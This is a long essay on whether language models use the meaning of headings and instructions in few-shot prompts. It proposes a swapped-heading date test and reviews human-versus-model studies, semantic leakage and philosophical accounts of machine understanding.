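Marking examples as right or wrong does not always help. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) added lists headed "Examples that satisfy this criterion" and "Examples that do NOT satisfy it" to written definitions of 236 criteria. A model could recover 0.046 bits of information about a set of judgments from the definition alone, and 0.048 bits with the examples added.

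This average understates the effect of the examples, because 131 of the criteria received none. Their scores still changed between runs, by 0.0005 bits on average with a standard deviation of 0.025. If the other 105 criteria account for the rest of the gain, they improved by about

(236 · 0.002 − 131 · 0.0005) / 105 ≈ 0.004 bits.

If the noise were the same, the standard error for 105 criteria would be 0.025 / √105 ≈ 0.0024 bits, so the gain is less than two standard errors from zero. Rounding in the scores makes the estimate even rougher. We would expect a small gain because the definition already included the rule that the examples illustrated. This comparison adds headings and examples together, so it does not isolate the effect of the headings' meaning.

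The prompts in *Corrective In-Context Learning* (2025) would allow a cleaner comparison. Each prompt contains eight examples, and each example shows a text, the label a model predicted and the correct label. Half of the predictions are wrong. Swapping the headings "Predicted label" and "Correct label" while leaving the labels in place would show whether a model uses the headings or just copies whichever label comes second.

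### A stronger test with dates

Nobody appears to have repeated Tang and colleagues' random-noun test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest published experiment on recent models is the one with "Instruction:" and "Example:", but its labels apply to a single false statement rather than a group of solved examples.

A repeat with the same descriptions would have the same weakness as the original. The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment, and it makes the answer depend on the descriptions:

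| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Task instruction | Write the date in words. |
| Heading | Day first: |
| In-context examples | 05/06/2019 → 5 June 2019 |
| | 11/02/2020 → 11 February 2020 |
| Heading | Month first: |
| In-context examples | 07/09/2018 → 9 July 2018 |
| | 10/01/2022 → 1 October 2022 |
| Test input | 03/04/2021, month first |

No day in these dates is later than the 12th, so you can't tell from the digits alone whether the day or the month comes first. The examples use both orders, and only the words "month first" indicate which one applies to the test date, so the right answer is 4 March 2021.

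A model could reach that answer by using the meaning of "month first" and reading 03 as March. Or it could find the same words above a group of examples and apply the pattern in those examples to the test date. This second strategy, matching, doesn't require knowing what "month" means.

Swapping the two headings over the examples, without changing the test input, makes the two strategies give different answers. "Month first" is now above the day-first dates, so a model that only matches headings answers 3 April, while a model that uses their meaning still answers 4 March. In another version, random nouns replace both headings, and the test input carries one of the same nouns, as in "03/04/2021, opportunist". The nouns have nothing to do with dates, so only matching can succeed.

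The test also needs the input "03/04/2021, day first". Otherwise a model that always reads dates in the American order would answer 4 March every time and seem to be using the meaning. In the random-noun column below, the test input carries the noun that stands above the month-first or the day-first examples:

| What the model does | Test input | True headings | Swapped headings | Random nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
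| Uses the meaning | Month first | 4 March | 4 March | No guidance |
| | Day first | 3 April | 3 April | No guidance |
| Matches headings | Month first | 4 March | 3 April | 4 March |
| | Day first | 3 April | 4 March | 3 April |
| Always reads the month first | Month first | 4 March | 4 March | 4 March |
| | Day first | 4 March | 4 March | 4 March |

The similar-words test could not distinguish between a model using a description's meaning and one matching the description to a heading. Its test sentence carried no description, so the model had nothing to match with the headings. The correct translation was also the same under every heading, so no answer would have revealed which strategy a model was using. With dates, each strategy predicts a definite answer, which a program can check exactly.

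A model may also mix strategies. Suppose that it uses the meaning on a share p of the inputs, matches on a share q, and otherwise always reads dates in one fixed order. Let T be its accuracy with true headings and S its accuracy with swapped headings, where the correct answer in both cases is the one that the words in the test input call for. With equal numbers of "day first" and "month first" inputs, the fixed order is right half the time, so

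T = (1 + p + q) / 2 and S = (1 + p − q) / 2.

Solving for the two shares gives

p = T + S − 1 and q = T − S.

In an invented example, a model that scored 98% with true headings and 30% with swapped ones would be using the meaning on 28% of the inputs and matching on 68%. With 200 independent test dates, the standard error of each score would be at most 3.5 points, far less than the 100 points that a model relying entirely on matching would lose after the swap.

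The calculation assumes that swapping the headings does not change the model's strategy, but it might. A careful person who saw "Month first" above a list of day-first dates might decide that the writer meant something unusual by the phrase and follow the examples. Goworek and Dubossarsky's model stopped following a stated definition after one sentence of contrary usage. An answer of 3 April therefore shows that the examples outweighed the heading, but the model may still be able to interpret the heading correctly. An experimenter could check this by giving it "03/04/2021, month first" with no examples.

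The order of the two groups should also vary. If "Month first" always headed the second group, a tendency to follow the later examples could be mistaken for an effect of the headings. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 film-review examples, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% with the edited examples last and 70.1% with them first. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher with them last (92.8%) than first (85.2%).

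The same design would work for translation. English "you" can become the informal *du* or the formal *Sie* in German, and a sentence like "Where do you live?" doesn't show which is right. The two groups of examples could have the headings "Informal" and "Formal", and the test input could be "Where do you live? (informal)". A model that used the meaning would write *Wo wohnst du?* under both true and swapped headings, while a model that only matched the label to the heading would switch to *Wo wohnen Sie?* after the swap. The experimenter could count the pronouns without using COMET.

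## What can these tests establish about understanding?

The date test could show that a model's answers depend on what a heading states. It is a further claim that the model understands the heading, and the evidence needed to support that claim depends partly on what "understand" means.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model registers the words | Any change in its probabilities when the words change | Identical probabilities for every wording |
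| Its output depends on their meaning | Answers that follow what the description states, across several wordings and with controls for format and word associations | No difference in a precise test, on a task where the description ought to matter |
| The model understands them | Success with the same meaning in many different uses and, on some views, a suitable internal organisation | Failures in many different uses that persist after researchers remove other possible causes |

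### Understanding without a change in the score

A person can understand the description "Examples with similar syntax" and still produce the same translation when "syntax" is changed to "opportunist". A translator may find the sentence easy enough to translate without the description, and a language student may know too little German to imitate the sentence structure.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick consider both possibilities for instructions. A model may lack the competence to do the task well enough for the instruction to matter, or it may lack compliance and ignore the instruction. They argue that neither explains their results. Their models reached good accuracy after a few examples, so they could do the task. The models also did worse with empty templates and some misleading ones, which would not have happened if they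 had ignored their prompts altogether.

The argument about compliance is weaker for descriptions. XGLM and Alpaca usually did better with the ensemble prompts than with the plain prompt, so they did not ignore the added lines altogether, but a model can respond to a description's position without using its content. Descriptions also aren't commands, so a model that ignores one has not failed to comply.

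Competence is also harder to establish. XGLM and Alpaca can both translate, but using the descriptions takes a separate skill, drawing vocabulary from one pair of examples and sentence structure from the other. Nobody has reported whether either model can do this even when directly prompted to.

Webson and Pavlick call a significant difference between kinds of instruction "necessary—but not sufficient" for language understanding. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but it is necessary only if the reader can do the task, pays attention to the instruction and would score differently by following it, as their own discussion of competence and compliance implies.

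### How people respond to strange instructions

The original study compared models with an imagined person. Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine anyone scoring 72% when the only text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. They later tested this assumption with two colleagues. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people and models the same 194 items, each of which put a pair of sentences into a template:

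| Kind of template | Templates | Sentence pairs per template | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Misleading | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Empty | 2 | 12 | 24 |

The researchers always scored accuracy at judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. For the misleading templates, they picked sentence pairs for which following the instruction gave the opposite answer. In one passage, a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The template's question is whether the passage has lots of words in common with a sentence that calls a female rabbit a buck. Following the instruction gives "yes", but the answer scored as correct is "no", because the sentence doesn't follow from the passage.

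The researchers collected 597 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person saw only one test item, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. Four control questions followed, two with a misleading type of instruction and two with a proper one. Participants earned 50 cents plus 10 cents per correct answer. The researchers excluded 93 people who finished all five questions in about 33 seconds or less, leaving 504.

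People did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. With the remark about Middle English, they scored 0.79, against 0.83 for T0++ and for Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned model), 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3.5. These gaps are too small to interpret, because each model answered only 12 items with this template and got 10, 10, 9 and 8 right, respectively. With 504 people spread over 194 items, the human score rests on about 31 answers and has a standard error of about 7 points. The sentence pairs were also deliberately easy, so 0.79 does not directly refute the doubt about 72% on the original, harder set. But people could clearly work out what to do without a useful instruction.

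People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. People usually did what the instruction asked, so they scored badly on the underlying task. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 still tended to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between templates. When the template asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people scored 0, which means they all answered the question they were asked. GPT-4 and T0++ scored 1, and the other two models scored 0.6.

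People's low scores did not come from an inability to do the underlying task, because the 384 who answered both proper control questions correctly showed the same pattern. The 238 with perfect scores on the misleading controls followed the instructions even more strictly, but this result is less informative. People who had received a misleading test item saw the same instruction again in those controls, so selecting for perfect scores favours people who tend to follow it.

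Experience with language research may also have shaped what people did by default. In a small pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in such research followed misleading instructions more than a group of 67 who were not screened for experience. Some of the regular participants may have learned to expect questions about whether one sentence follows from another, much as a model can learn a habit in training.

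A second pilot came closer to in-context learning. Each student answered 32 questions under a single instruction, and eight students were told after each answer whether it was correct. Whatever the instruction asked, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about whether the second sentence followed from the first. One student began by judging paraphrases, as instructed, but soon worked out from the feedback what the researchers wanted. A student who had the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases. So people, like models, may let examples override an instruction.

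Other students judged, without feedback, whether sentences were grammatical. Every sentence was, and after answering "yes" many times they began to doubt the question. One wrote that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement" and answered on that basis. This student knew what "grammatical" meant but began to give the same kind of answer as T0++, which had seemed to misunderstand a nearly identical question in the original study. The pilot had only a few students per instruction, so it shows that people can respond this way but not how often they do.

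The mistaken assumption about irrelevant instructions is an example of what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains the term as judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The opposite mistake is to infer from equal scores that people and models work in the same way. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) warns that models may use correlations to solve problems that people solve with concepts. Here, the misleading instructions showed that people and T0++ were using the instruction differently, which the irrelevant ones could not have shown.

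### Would people do worse with random nouns?

No one has shown that people would translate worse with "examples with similar nobody" above the examples. Most would probably assume the phrase was a mistake and keep translating. If so, we have little reason to doubt a model's understanding when it does the same.

Bayes' rule shows how much the missing human result matters. Let U mean that a reader understands the descriptions, and N that random nouns don't lower the reader's score. Then

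P(U | N) / P(not U | N) = [P(U) / P(not U)] · [P(N | U) / P(N | not U)].

Suppose that 80% of readers who understand the descriptions would do no worse with random nouns, and that 95% of readers who don't understand them would do no worse either. If we began with a 50% probability that a model understands, the result would lower it only to 46%. A misleading instruction can be much more informative. If 10% of readers who understand it would fail to follow it, against 90% of those who don't, a failure to follow it lowers the probability from 50% to 10%. (These percentages are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments on people.)

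An experiment with people would work better in an invented language than in German, because fluent German speakers don't need the examples. Participants would see two groups of translated sentences, one chosen for its words and the other for its word order, and then translate a new sentence with true, swapped or random headings on the groups. Swapped headings might well affect people more than random nouns, since readers can act on a plausible but false heading and easily dismiss an absurd one. By that reasoning, XGLM's higher score with swapped descriptions is better evidence about understanding than its success with random nouns, but it is still weak because the swapped descriptions were partly true.

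### Changed answers without understanding

If random nouns had lowered the scores, that wouldn't have proved understanding either, because a word can influence an answer by association. After reading that a man likes yellow, for example, a model may write that he drives a school bus. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for this and found that instruction-tuned models tended to show more of it.

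This could be a crude inference about what sort of person likes yellow. *Guilt by Association* (Hazel Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested that possibility by attaching the irrelevant fact to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, still gave answers closer in meaning to "koalas" than expected by chance. In four of them, the effect was stronger when the fact concerned a different person.

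In a second experiment, the models guessed the gender of a person who had either shopped at a place such as a cosmetics store or only walked past it. When the person only passed something stereotypically female, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across female and male stereotypes, passing by produced 73% of the shift that direct involvement did. Hazel Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities of "he" and "she" in four models without instruction tuning. Passing by multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by e^0.66 ≈ 1.9, and direct involvement by e^0.81 ≈ 2.2. Most of the effect therefore came from the presence of the word rather than from what the sentence stated about the person.

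The same thing could happen in translation. To translate "the doctor" into German, a model must choose between *der Arzt* (male) and *die Ärztin* (female), and the heading "Examples with similar spokeswoman" might make it choose *Ärztin* more often. The noun's meaning would then have changed the translation without the model using it as a description of the examples. A useful control would include the same noun in a line that doesn't describe the examples, such as "This book has a chapter on syntax." If that line changed the translations as much as "Examples with similar syntax" did, association would be enough to explain the effect.

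The date test can also rule out simple associations. Suppose that a model sees "03/04/2021" with one of four notes, "month first", "day first", "month second" or "day second", and no examples. If each word had a separate influence, the log-odds of reading the month first would be

a(noun) + b(position).

To answer correctly every time, the model would need

a(month) + b(first) > 0 and a(day) + b(second) > 0,
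a(month) + b(second) < 0 and a(day) + b(first) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the top line gives a(month) + a(day) + b(first) + b(second) > 0. Adding the two in the bottom line makes the same sum less than zero, so the four inequalities cannot all hold. A model that passes must therefore combine the words in some way. It could still have memorised the four phrases, so an experimenter should also try new ones, such as "in the American order".

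### Is robust use enough?

People have long disputed whether memorised phrases could amount to understanding. *Machine understanding* (Huili Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the dispute with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and is right on 83% of a test. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², which leaves out air resistance, and is right on 76%. Someone who thinks understanding means performing well might prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks it depends on what is inside a program would prefer EQUATION.

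Accounts based on performance can also favour EQUATION if they require success in new cases, because LOOK-UP fails for any time that is not in its table. Huili Chen and colleagues connect such accounts with some forms of behaviourism, with Alan Turing's test, and with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who identified a word's meaning with its use. Turing's subject, however, was intelligence. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) defends a similar view of language models, in which understanding is not something additional to performance. It imagines a robot doorman and argues that, even if engineers could fully describe its internal workings, it would be strange to deny that the robot understood what people said to it.

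If robust use is enough for understanding, the translation experiment tested only one use of a description, and not a very natural one. Researchers could also ask a model which pair of examples shares words with the test sentence, have it write new examples to fit a heading, or ask it to correct a false heading. By that standard, a model that did all of this in unfamiliar cases would understand the descriptions even if they never improved its translations, while translating slightly better with true headings would not be enough if the model failed everything else.

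A more pragmatic view treats understanding as an assumption that helps us predict behaviour. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argue that we attribute mental states to others mainly for this reason. Assuming that XGLM understood the headings was a poor guide to its behaviour, because it implied that swapping them would lower the score. The same assumption works better for GPT-5.5, which was much less likely to repeat a false answer after "Example:" than after "Instruction:".

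It is also reasonable to read the word "care" in the title of the study by Tang and colleagues as shorthand. Here, "might not care" can only mean that the content effect is small or absent. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares such language to saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. That remark is harmless because nobody takes it literally, but similar remarks about a language model can more easily mislead people.

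### Accounts that require more than use

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block both offered examples of apparent understanding without real understanding. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Both examples suggest that understanding requires more than behaviour, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

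For Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, it requires the right internal organisation. They distinguish three levels of understanding, and each would need different evidence in the case of a heading such as "Examples with similar syntax":

- **Concepts:** The model needs an internal feature that responds to "similar syntax", "the same sentence structure" and equivalent phrases in other languages, but not to every mention of grammar. The feature must also affect the output. When researchers greatly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the model described itself as the bridge.
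- **The current state of affairs:** The model must keep track of which heading belongs to which examples. The best precedent is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When researchers flipped a disc in its internal representation of the board, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board. A similar edit to a translation model could attach "syntax" to the other pair of examples.
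- **Principles:** The model needs a general procedure for using examples in whatever respect a heading names, including headings it has never met.

A model that only matches headings in the date test might use something like an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The mechanism works even on random tokens, but Beckmann and Queloz don't consider it principled understanding.

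They also point out that a model can have both a sophisticated mechanism and a shortcut. Near the end of a game, the Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then. A translation model might likewise be able to use a heading but not do so when the sentence is easy to translate without it. We could then learn from unchanged scores which mechanism the model used, but not which ones it had.

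Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, holds that understanding requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, stays reliably connected to its subject and supports good predictions, and argues that deep learning systems often have one. Whether a system meets this standard depends on what it is supposed to understand. XGLM could represent very well which examples resemble the test sentence, and how, without connecting any of this to the word "syntax". It would then understand the examples but not their descriptions.

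Other accounts of understanding require conscious experience or a suitable history, such as contact with the things that words refer to. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) imagines a chatbot that outperforms people at every task but supposedly has no subjective experience. Someone who would say that this chatbot understands can settle whether a model does with increasingly difficult tests, but someone who would deny it could not treat any result with random nouns as evidence for or against understanding. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding based on experience. The tests with altered descriptions provide evidence only about functional understanding.

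### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what speakers know of their language (competence) from what they say on a given occasion (performance). Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt this distinction to machines in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. Their "competence" covers any capacity the researcher wants to measure, including the ability to understand an instruction, whereas Webson and Pavlick's "lack of competence" concerns the underlying task.

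Millière and Rathkopf list three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence, and all three could have affected the translation study:

- **Extra demands of the task:** The headings are vague. XGLM and Alpaca also read the examples before the test sentence, when they cannot yet represent how the two are alike. They have to make the comparison later, while reading the test sentence or translating it. Putting a copy of that sentence at the top of the prompt would remove this difficulty.
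- **Too little computation:** The models translated directly, without first writing out which words or structures to borrow from the examples.
- **Interference from another mechanism:** A well-practised translation routine could override the influence of the headings.

One way to reduce such demands is to measure probabilities instead of asking for answers. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to text, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. For the descriptions, a researcher could compute

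Δ = log P(prompt with true headings) − log P(prompt with swapped headings),

where the prompt ends with the test sentence and the model translates nothing. Half of the prompts should have the word-based examples first and half the syntax-based ones, so that a general preference for one order of headings cancels out. A positive average would show that the model's probabilities reflect whether the headings fit, even if its translations don't.

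Separating competence from performance can excuse any failure, so a proposed obstacle is only convincing if removing it improves performance. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe an example. In a standard test of reasoning about beliefs, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and has to guess what is inside. GPT-3.5 passed the ordinary version but often failed when the bag was transparent, and the psychologist Tomer Ullman concluded that such models probably do not represent other people's beliefs. Later researchers spelled out what a transparent bag allows a person to see, and many of the models' errors disappeared, so at least some of the failures had come from poor knowledge of transparent bags.

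The same remedy would suit the translation prompt. The heading could read "These two examples share words with the sentence you will translate at the end, so use them for vocabulary." If true headings like this helped and swapped ones hurt, the vague original wording would be a good explanation for the earlier result. If the content effect stayed near zero after researchers removed this and the other obstacles, it would be much harder to argue that the model had a competence the experiment failed to reveal.
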